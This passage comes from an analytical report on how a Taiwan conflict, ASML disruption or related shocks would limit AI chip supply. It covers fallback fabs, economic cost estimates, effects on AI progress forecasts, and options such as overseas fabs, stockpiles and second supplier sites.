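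This option would hardly help if Taiwan were cut off, because most advanced phone chips come from the same fabs. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that Apple could lose more than 90 percent of its iPhone sales in a war. There is also little unused AI capacity to draw on. According to Stratechery, TSMC's chief, C.C. Wei, has said AI companies are short of chips, not power.

### Why older fabs would replace less than they seem to

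If EUV machines were lost, fabs could still make 7 nm chips, but these would replace less of the lost computing power than the threefold gap in speed between Nvidia's 7 nm A100 and its newer B100 suggests. Patel argues that a model spread over more and weaker chips loses time moving data between them, and that slower memory and networking add to the loss. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, already divided its model among 160 processors to serve customers.

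Number formats also make the comparison misleading. Nvidia designed the A100 mainly for 16-bit numbers, its Hopper chips for 8-bit and its Rubin chips for 4-bit and 6-bit. Shorter numbers need less memory and less circuitry, so comparing the chips at 16 bits understates what the newer ones can do. Nvidia could design a new 7 nm chip that uses shorter numbers too.

Nvidia could also put several 7 nm chips in one package, as Huawei does. Patel accepts this, but says that TSMC's customers can do the same with 3 nm chips, so better packaging would not close the gap.

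The amount of AI compute that 7 nm fabs could supply depends heavily on how much work their chips do per gigawatt. Patel's interviewer guessed that the world might have capacity for 150,000 7 nm wafers a month. If a gigawatt of 7 nm chips also took 55,000 wafers, those fabs could supply roughly 33 GW a year. That would equal 11 GW of modern chips if each gigawatt did a third as much work as a modern one. It would equal less than 2 GW if each did a twentieth as much, as Hopper does compared with Blackwell on some models. The true figure is probably between the two, and reaching it would require the fabs to stop making everything else.

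TSMC also has most of its 7 nm capacity in Taiwan, so falling back to 7 nm chips would mainly help if EUV machines failed or ASML stopped delivering them. These chips would still need HBM, so the fallback would help little in a shortage of Korean memory.

### Fabs in other countries

Samsung and Intel already make some AI chips. Nvidia chose Samsung to make a processor it announced in March 2026, and Tesla has ordered chips for its robots from Samsung's Texas fab. TSMC's Arizona site could also supply processors if other companies packaged them.

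Estimates of how long these companies would take to replace Taiwan vary widely. The online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report in which other firms catch up with TSMC in 20 months, and a discussion in which processor production falls to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. Twenty months seems too short for replacing TSMC's output, since a single fab can take more than five years to bring into production. But 15 years seems too long, because Samsung, Intel and TSMC's overseas fabs would already have working processes to copy.

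Patel says that even if all of TSMC's process engineers escaped from Taiwan, they would need a long time to rebuild the company's capacity in Arizona or elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that American fabs will make a meaningful difference before the AI contest with China reaches a decisive stage, partly because of shortages of labour and water.

### Getting more from the same chips

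AI companies could also serve more customers with their existing chips by processing more requests together, which produces more text per chip but makes each user wait longer. Patel estimates that Anthropic could have cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model to a quarter or a fifth by running it at about half the speed. It didn't, because customers preferred the faster version, but they might accept a slower one in a severe shortage.

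Better algorithms can make both training and everyday use more efficient. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress makes training about 3.5 times as efficient each year. In the earlier example, a year of this progress could let 115 chips do the work of about 400 chips running the old algorithms, but that is still less than half of what 250 chips could do with the same improvement.

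Algorithms might also improve more slowly during a shortage, because researchers test new ideas by training models, which takes chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many efficiency gains appear only at large scale, so limits on chips would make new improvements harder to find and to use. If so, the companies with the most chips would also benefit most from new algorithms.

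### Which AI companies would be hit hardest?

Companies that already own chips or have long contracts would have a large advantage. Patel says that most of OpenAI's compute is on five-year contracts, and that more than 98 percent of the compute that CoreWeave, a cloud company, rents out is on contracts of over three years. A newcomer could bid only for the small amount on short contracts, at prices raised by the shortage.

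Established companies would still miss their growth plans. In March 2026, Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic each had 2 to 2.5 GW of compute, and expected both to reach at least 5 GW by the end of the year. A disruption that stopped such an expansion would leave a company with at most half the compute it had planned for, and perhaps unable to serve some customers.

**Training and everyday use** would compete for the same chips. Suppose a company has 100 chips and uses 60 for research and training and 40 to serve customers. Over a year, the company gets 15 more chips and its customers' use doubles. Serving customers now takes 80 chips, which leaves 35 for research and training, a cut of 42 percent. The company could protect research by raising prices or limiting use, but this would be expensive. Patel's figures for Anthropic imply that each gigawatt used for customers supported about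 $15 billion of revenue a year.

Most companies would probably cut back on both serving users and training new models. Everyday users would see higher prices and slower responses, and the largest training runs would stop growing. A company with wealthy backers might accept losing customers in order to keep training, especially if it thought a better model would soon pay for itself.

**The United States and China** would suffer differently in each case. Chinese fabs have no EUV machines, so a halt to EUV deliveries or servicing would affect only their competitors. Losing Taiwan's chip production would hurt American AI companies most, because the narrow American lead in AI depends largely on better chips made there, according to Lawfare.

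But the United States would start with far more compute, and Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. If Nvidia lost 90 percent of its production and Huawei lost none, Nvidia would still produce about two and a half times as much as Huawei. China would probably also lose access to Nvidia's chips, legal and smuggled. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* therefore argues that the United States might keep much of its advantage, depending on how quickly each country expanded its own production.

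That seems right for the first year or two. China would gain ground over a longer period if its fabs kept growing while American companies waited for replacements for TSMC. The essay also warns that Taiwan's chips could become leverage in negotiations. To end a blockade, for example, the United States might agree to loosen its export controls, which would help China more than the blockade itself.

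European companies could lose access to chips even if Taiwan kept some of its production. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) describes an exercise in which European officials considered what would happen if Taiwan's chip exports fell by half, and thought their economies could cope. The participants representing Taiwan and the United States then told them that the United States would get all the remaining chips, because Taiwan depended on American military support.

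### How much would a Taiwan conflict cost?

The most detailed recent estimate comes from Bloomberg Economics, which modelled several scenarios in February 2026. The table gives the loss of economic output in the first year.

| Scenario | World | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between the United States and China | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% |
| Blockade of Taiwan | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| Higher tension without a major crisis | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

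The war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. South Korea would lose 23 percent of its output and Japan 14.7 percent. The economists assumed Taiwan would lose 40 percent, based on other modern wars.

The model combines three kinds of damage: missing chips, lost trade and falling financial markets. Cutting off Taiwan removes 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31 percent of less advanced ones. In a war, China also stops exporting chips, trade between the United States and China ends, and fighting disrupts ports across East Asia. For simplicity, Bloomberg Economics assumed that the war and the blockade each last a year, but it thought the war could plausibly last a few months and a blockade would probably end much sooner than the year assumed.

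The most important assumption is that factories reduce production in proportion to the chips they lose, so a manufacturer with 60 percent fewer chips makes 60 percent fewer phones. This would overstate the damage if companies had large stocks or could save chips for their most valuable products, and understate it if one missing chip stopped a whole product. Bloomberg Economics estimates that the world would lose more than 15 percent of its output if every industry that uses chips stopped completely.

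AI companies would probably fare worse than the model's average manufacturer, because they depend on the newest chips, and Taiwan makes more than 80 percent of logic at 5 nm and below. The economists say their estimate for the United States may be too low, because American investment and share prices rely heavily on optimism about AI. A crash would make it harder for AI companies to pay for chips, data centres and research, but it would also reduce demand, so the shortage of chips might be smaller than the loss of production.

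Other estimates provide only a limited check. Bloomberg's earlier figures, reported in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, put the world's loss from a year-long blockade at 5 percent. That is almost the same as the 2026 estimate, but both come from Bloomberg. In June 2026, Leonard reported another Bloomberg estimate, which put the world's loss in a war at just over 8 percent and Germany's at about 14 percent, roughly twice China's. This implies that China would lose about 7 percent, not the 11 percent published four months earlier.

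Rhodium, a research firm, gives a much lower figure of $2 to 3 trillion, according to AllMind AI's *Taiwan conflict ‘catastrophic’ for China*, which summarises a German Marshall Fund study. Raymond Greene, the top American representative in Taiwan, said in September that a conflict could cost more than the Second World War (Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026)). These estimates are more useful for comparing scenarios than for predicting a total, because they depend so much on how long the conflict lasts and who joins it.

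### What would a halt do to AI progress?

The effect of a disruption depends on how far better research can make up for missing chips. Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which research can't make up for them. They measure AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

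In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, so algorithmic progress also depends on growth in compute. If time horizon rises as a fixed power of efficiency times compute, as the past trend suggests, its growth rate is proportional to that of compute:

growth of time horizon = constant × growth of compute

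Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of time horizon. In the example at the start of this section, compute grows by 15 percent in a year instead of 150 percent, which on a logarithmic scale is 15 percent of the normal rate. If this slower growth continued and algorithmic progress had adjusted to it, time horizon would take almost four years to double instead of seven months.

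The researchers tested part of the model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which each family's models use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Time horizon rose fairly steadily with compute in both, but two families are weak evidence for a general law. The researchers also used the model to study a slowdown in OpenAI's planned spending after 2028. They projected that AI able to complete a month-long task half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The projected delay was seven years for an 80 percent success rate.

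The model assumes that extra researchers, human or AI, cannot make up for a shortage of compute. This assumption is the main point of disagreement. If AI systems can do enough of the research, they might keep finding better algorithms with a fixed number of chips.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine when algorithmic progress would speed up without more chips or people in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. For progress to speed up, each round has to produce a larger improvement than the one before, even as new ideas become harder to find. They estimate that this requires a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. The actual figure has been around 9 percent since AI coding agents appeared, but it has been rising.

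If 9 percent is about right, a halt in chip supply now would slow AI progress. A halt in a year or two might slow it less, if AI has taken over more of the research by then. But AI systems doing research need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues list both needs as possible bottlenecks, so passing the 15 percent threshold would not guarantee that progress kept accelerating during a long shortage.

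The timing of a disruption also matters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial, deliberate slowdown in development. Losing a year of ASML's deliveries from January 2027 would barely affect that forecast, because chip sales would not fall until about 2028. Losing Taiwan's chip production in early 2027 could affect it, because companies would run short of new chips by mid-2027.

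Forecasts for the 2030s are more exposed to both. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticises AI forecasters for rarely including a war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI. It cites the prediction market Manifold, which gave a 22 percent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. The essay suggests the first figure might be a bit high, and Bloomberg Economics did not think war was imminent. Even a chance half as large would add years to the later end of a forecast that depends on steadily growing compute.

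## What could make the supply chain less fragile?

Chipmakers and governments are spending the most on new fabs outside Taiwan, which protect against a war, blockade or earthquake there. These fabs all use ASML's machines, so they don't reduce the dependence on ASML. Stocks of parts and materials cost far less and protect against short interruptions anywhere in the chain. Governments have paid for very little spare capacity for emergencies.

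### Fabs outside Taiwan

The largest project is TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, where the company plans to invest $265 billion. The first fab there is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026 (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026) and now contributes to TSMC's profits (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). TSMC gave newer dates for its 3 nm fabs on its October results call (transcribed in 张, *台积电法说会*).

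| TSMC fab | Process | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | N4 (4 nm class) | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second | N3 | Installing equipment, production planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third | N2 and A16 (2 nm class and newer) | Equipment due from September 2027, production by the end of the decade |
| Arizona, fourth | not announced | Site preparation had begun by July |
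| Arizona, fifth | not announced | Construction began on 4 December |
| Japan, second | N3 | Production planned for 2028 |

Estimates of output are rough. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)* gives 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month for the first fab and a target of 50,000 for the second, 30,000 of them at 3 nm. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI compute takes 55,000 wafers at 3 nm. At that rate, the second fab could support about 6.5 GW of AI compute a year if AI companies got all of its 3 nm output. That is about a tenth of the 62 GW a year that the world's EUV machines could support by 2030 if 30 percent of their time went to AI chips.

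Arizona should have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below once the company finishes all the fabs it has announced, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 that the schedule would "depend on the market situation" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*). TSMC also plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six abroad.

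The American fabs will have little capacity to spare in a crisis. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) cites Taiwanese press reports that customers have already booked all the capacity at four of them. If Taiwan were cut off, these fabs could maintain their own output but could not replace much of Taiwan's.

**Packaging** is further behind. The Arizona fab made its first chips for Nvidia's GB300 accelerator in mid-2026, but they still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging, according to TechNews' *輝達首批美國生產 GB300 晶片台積電 Fab 21 下線，但還要運回台灣封裝* (2026). TSMC started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. In June it signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging company, to expand advanced packaging and testing in the United States (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*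 (2026)). When Amkor began building its own Arizona plant in 2025, it expected to start production in early 2028.

Even with local packaging, an accelerator made in Arizona would need HBM, most of which comes from South Korea. SK Hynix plans to stack and package HBM in Indiana from 2028, but would still make the memory wafers in Korea. The Arizona fabs also need Japanese resist and mask blanks.

**Cost** is harder to estimate because it depends on who is paying. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years. If those fabs bring in a tenth of its revenue and its overall margin is 66 percent, a 2-point loss means that the fabs in Taiwan have a margin of 68 percent and the overseas ones 48 percent. Goods that sell for $100 would cost $32 to make in Taiwan and $52 abroad, about 60 percent more. Part of the difference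 is the temporary cost of starting up new fabs.

Customers pay only some of the difference. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost 5 to 20 percent more than chips from Taiwan. TSMC now says openly that its prices will vary by place of production, according to SETN's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. AI companies can easily afford the increase. In Epoch AI's example of a processor that costs $5,000 to make and sells for $40,000, a 20 percent rise in the total production cost would add 2.5 percent to the price.

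**Other chipmakers** protect against trouble at TSMC as well as in Taiwan. Intel began volume production on 18A, its 2 nm-class process, in Arizona in late 2025, and it has its own packaging plant in New Mexico. But Panther Lake, the first processor to use 18A, also contains a chip that TSMC makes. Samsung changed its plans for its fab in Taylor, Texas, from a 4 nm-class process to 2 nm, and in 2025 it won a $16.5 billion order from Tesla. Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy state support, made its first 2 nm transistors in Hokkaido in 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. It has never made chips in volume, so its date is less certain than TSMC's.

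TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Rapidus all buy their EUV machines from ASML, and TSMC plans to start using ASML's high-NA machines in 2030. Spreading fabs across more countries lowers the risk from a disaster in Taiwan, but if ASML stopped supplying parts and engineers, fabs in Arizona and Hokkaido would run into trouble at about the same time as those in Tainan.

New fabs even add to the shortage of machines. By Patel's figures, each wafer needs 20 EUV passes and a machine can do 75 passes an hour, so making 30,000 3 nm wafers a month takes about 12 machines, nearly a fifth of what ASML expects to ship in 2026. Until ASML can build more machines than its customers want, equipping a reserve fab would take machines away from a fab that could be making chips.

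### What can be stored, and for how long

Stockpiles work best when the supplier will recover, or customers can find another one, within months. Fabs used them to get through the recent shortages of neon, quartz and helium. The times below are approximate.

| Item | How long it keeps | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid helium | about six weeks in a container | It boils off |
| EUV resist | up to a year | It expires, so fabs have to use and replace it constantly |
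| Gallium, germanium and rare earths | many years | Few, because chipmakers need small amounts |
| Spare parts for EUV machines | years | They are of little use without people who can fit and align them |
| HBM and finished processors | years | Newer chips make them less valuable |

Helium keeps far longer underground as a gas. The US government stored it that way in Texas for decades, but sold the reserve to Messer, a gas company, in 2024, two years before Qatar's exports stopped. For a fab, recycling is the better protection, because it makes stocks last longer and saves money in normal years.

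**Spare parts** may be the most neglected reserve. ASML earned about €6.5 billion in 2024 from servicing and upgrading all its machines, including DUV. A year's supply of EUV parts for every fab would therefore cost less than a large new fab. This stock would protect fabs against a fire at a parts factory, a transport stoppage or a sudden export ban. Fabs would need many spares of the parts that wear out fastest. At the 2019 rate of about one droplet generator per machine per month, a fab with 20 machines would use 240 a year, although newer generators last longer. Each fab would also need local engineers who could restore a machine to full performance after a repair.

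**Finished chips** are expensive to stockpile. An H100 rents for over $15,000 a year, so leaving one on a shelf for three months loses nearly $4,000 in rent. A three-month reserve would cover less than a tenth of the three to five years needed to replace Taiwan's fabs. AI companies get more from running their chips straight away, since chips already in data centres keep working even if the fabs stop.

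Memory is a better candidate for stockpiling, because a missing HBM stack can delay a processor worth much more. This has worked for Huawei, which is using Samsung HBM from its stockpile in some of the accelerators it is making in 2026.

TSMC's inventory gives little protection. At the end of September it held 82 days' worth, down from 87 in June. But a wafer takes about three months to make, so much of this is probably unfinished wafers inside its fabs, most of which are in Taiwan.

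### Second sites for ASML and its suppliers

ASML depends on single main sites for the light source, the drive laser, the optics, the mask stage and final assembly. Suppose each of the five has a 1 percent chance every year of an accident that closes it for a long time. The chance that at least one closes is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percent a year. A second site for final assembly alone would lower this only to about 4 percent, because any of the other four could still stop production. If all five had a second site that could do the whole job, and accidents struck the sites independently, the chance would fall to about 0.05 percent.

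A single large investment, such as an ASML factory in the United States, would protect the supply chain less than it seems to, because the factory would still need mirrors from Oberkochen and lasers from Ditzingen. ASML could start by backing up the site that would take longest to rebuild, which is probably ZEISS's mirror plant. But ZEISS would have to staff a second plant partly with specialists from the first, who are already needed there to increase output. It would probably take at least five years to get a second plant working.

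ASML's second large campus is in Eindhoven, a short drive from its factory in Veldhoven. After 2029 it should reduce the damage from a fire at either site. It won't help much with a regional power failure, and it leaves all final assembly under Dutch export law.

A cheaper measure is to keep copies of the most important tools, drawings and test equipment at another site, and to train some staff there. This could shorten the recovery after an accident, though it would not keep output going in the meantime. Rival lithography methods could eventually end the dependence on EUV, but none is likely to do so this decade.

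### Why nobody pays for an idle fab

An advanced fab costs more than $10 billion, according to Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) in *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*. Spread over five years, that is more than $2 billion a year, even if the fab produces no chips.

Suppose a fab kept in reserve has a 2 percent chance each year of being needed. In a crisis it would save the world economy $400 billion, but its owner would earn only $20 billion from the extra sales. The expected benefit is $8 billion a year for the world economy and $0.4 billion for the owner. If the fab's annual cost fell between those two amounts, it would be worth building but would lose money for its owner, so no company would build it.

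The owner of the reserve gets so little because most of the benefit goes to others, such as carmakers and their employees, who can keep working. A chipmaker might also doubt that it could charge crisis prices, since governments could cap them or decide who got the chips. One customer can't easily pay for the reserve either. If Nvidia did, its costs would rise every year, and its rivals might still get some of the chips in an emergency.

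Companies buy capacity ahead of demand when they expect to use it soon. ASML is preparing to build 110 machines in 2028 without having orders for all of them, and TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. If demand is then lower than expected, the industry will have spare capacity it didn't plan for.

Akimitsu points out that competition authorities can do little about the most concentrated parts of the chain because those parts are under foreign or state control. The remaining options are export controls and industrial policy.

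The United States committed $52.7 billion through its 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, less than TSMC alone will invest in 2026. TSMC's share was $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loan guarantees (*TSMC Arizona*). The grants covered a tenth of the $65 billion that TSMC then planned to spend in Arizona, but only 2.5 percent of the $265 billion it now plans. They may well have helped bring the first three fabs to Arizona, but they can't explain much of the later expansion. At the time of the award, the second fab was due to start production in 2028, according to NIST, which runs the programme. TSMC brought it forward because American customers asked it to, Focus Taiwan (2026) reported. The threat of American tariffs probably mattered too.

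Europe has made less progress. The European Chips Act of 2023 aimed to mobilise up to €43 billion and to double Europe's share of world chip production to 20 percent by 2030. In 2025, the European Court of Auditors reported that the European Commission's forecast was 11.7 percent. Intel cancelled a planned €30 billion fab in Magdeburg, and Wolfspeed dropped a planned power-chip fab in Ensdorf. TSMC is building a subsidised plant in Germany, but it will make chips for cars and industry, so it would not help to replace AI processors.

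Both acts mainly pay companies to build fabs, which the companies will run as close to full capacity as they can. The European act also lets the Commission order some subsidised fabs to put critical orders first in a crisis, which changes who gets the chips but doesn't produce more of them. A government that wanted reserve capacity would have to pay companies to keep it ready, as some electricity markets pay power stations to stand by. It could start with packaging, where spare capacity costs less than in a fab and needs no EUV machines.

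### Finding the suppliers nobody knows about

A chipmaker knows its own suppliers, but often not the companies that supply them. If two resist makers buy the same ingredient from one plant, using both as suppliers gives the chipmaker less protection than it appears to. Secrecy makes this hard to discover. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem*, by Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues (2026), cites a survey in which a third of the chemical products used in chip factories contained at least one trade-secret ingredient.

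The European Chips Act set up an industrial alliance of chip companies, governments and the Commission, which keeps a "chance-and-risk matrix". The matrix plots each risk or opportunity by its estimated impact in millions of euros and the resources needed to deal with it. Salkić and colleagues, several of whom work at the German chipmaker Infineon, built a system that automatically supplies information for the matrix.

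Their system searches for public documents from five companies: Intel, Infineon, Texas Instruments, the gas supplier Air Liquide and the wafer maker Siltronic. A language model picks out every risk and opportunity, and software merges those that look like duplicates. Each remaining item gets a score:

score = category weight × recency × event factor

The category weight ranges from 0.8 to 1.4 and is highest for geopolitical risks. Recency falls by about 10 percent for each year since the latest document that mentions the item. The event factor is 1 for an item not linked to any past events and rises with the importance of any linked events.

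A geopolitical risk from a 2024 document that is linked to the highest-scoring event, the American export controls on China, scores 1.4 × 0.905 × 1.33, or about 1.7. A risk from the same year that has no linked event and is in a category with the lowest weight scores 0.8 × 0.905, or about 0.7. The language model then raises or lowers the scores of each company's top 100 risks and top 100 opportunities by up to half, according to their relevance to chipmaking and to Europe. An expert then ranks the ten most important of each.

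The system produced 76,207 items. A second language model checked 500 of them and judged 76 percent fully valid and 92.6 percent at least partly valid. The average correlation with the experts' rankings was 0.55 for risks and 0.72 for opportunities, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

These results are weaker than they look. Only one expert assessed each company, and that expert chose from the system's own list while seeing its scores. For Siltronic's risks, the correlation was only 0.24. Salkić and colleagues conclude that trade restrictions are the main risk common to all five companies, but the formula already gives geopolitical risks extra weight. It gives less weight to staffing, although skilled workers are among the hardest parts of this chain to replace.

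The system also can't find what companies leave out of their reports, such as the name of a supplier's supplier, and nobody has measured how many risks it misses. It doesn't estimate time to survive or time to recover. Simchi-Levi's study of Ford estimated both for each site, and found large risks in cheap parts that a search of annual reports might well miss. A similar study of the chip supply chain would require suppliers to share confidential data, perhaps with a government agency that kept it secret. The study would cost little compared with a fab and could show which stockpiles and second sites to pay for first.

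### Objections to spreading production

The usual economic objection to subsidizing fabs is that governments can end up bidding for the same one, so the winner pays more and the world gets no extra capacity. The money may still be well spent if the fab would otherwise have gone to Taiwan, because it reduces the concentration there. It is largely wasted if Arizona and Texas, or Germany and France, are competing for a fab that would have been built outside Asia anyway. Governments could avoid some of this waste by agreeing who will pay for what, but each would have to trust the others to share chips in a crisis.

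Duplicate fabs also need more land, water, energy and equipment. Participants in the workshop that Arnez-Jordan and colleagues ran in early 2025 saw a conflict between national self-sufficiency and environmental goals. They preferred what the paper calls strategic interdependence, in which countries build some local capacity but keep relying on one another. For AI chips, that probably means sharing a few large sites among allies, since small national fabs would be expensive and still need the same foreign machines.

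Moving fabs might also weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield", but probably not by much before 2030. Even if Arizona reaches its 30 percent share, most of TSMC's newest capacity will still be in Taiwan. Stocks of spare parts and better knowledge of suppliers don't carry this risk and would help fabs in Taiwan as much as those in Arizona.
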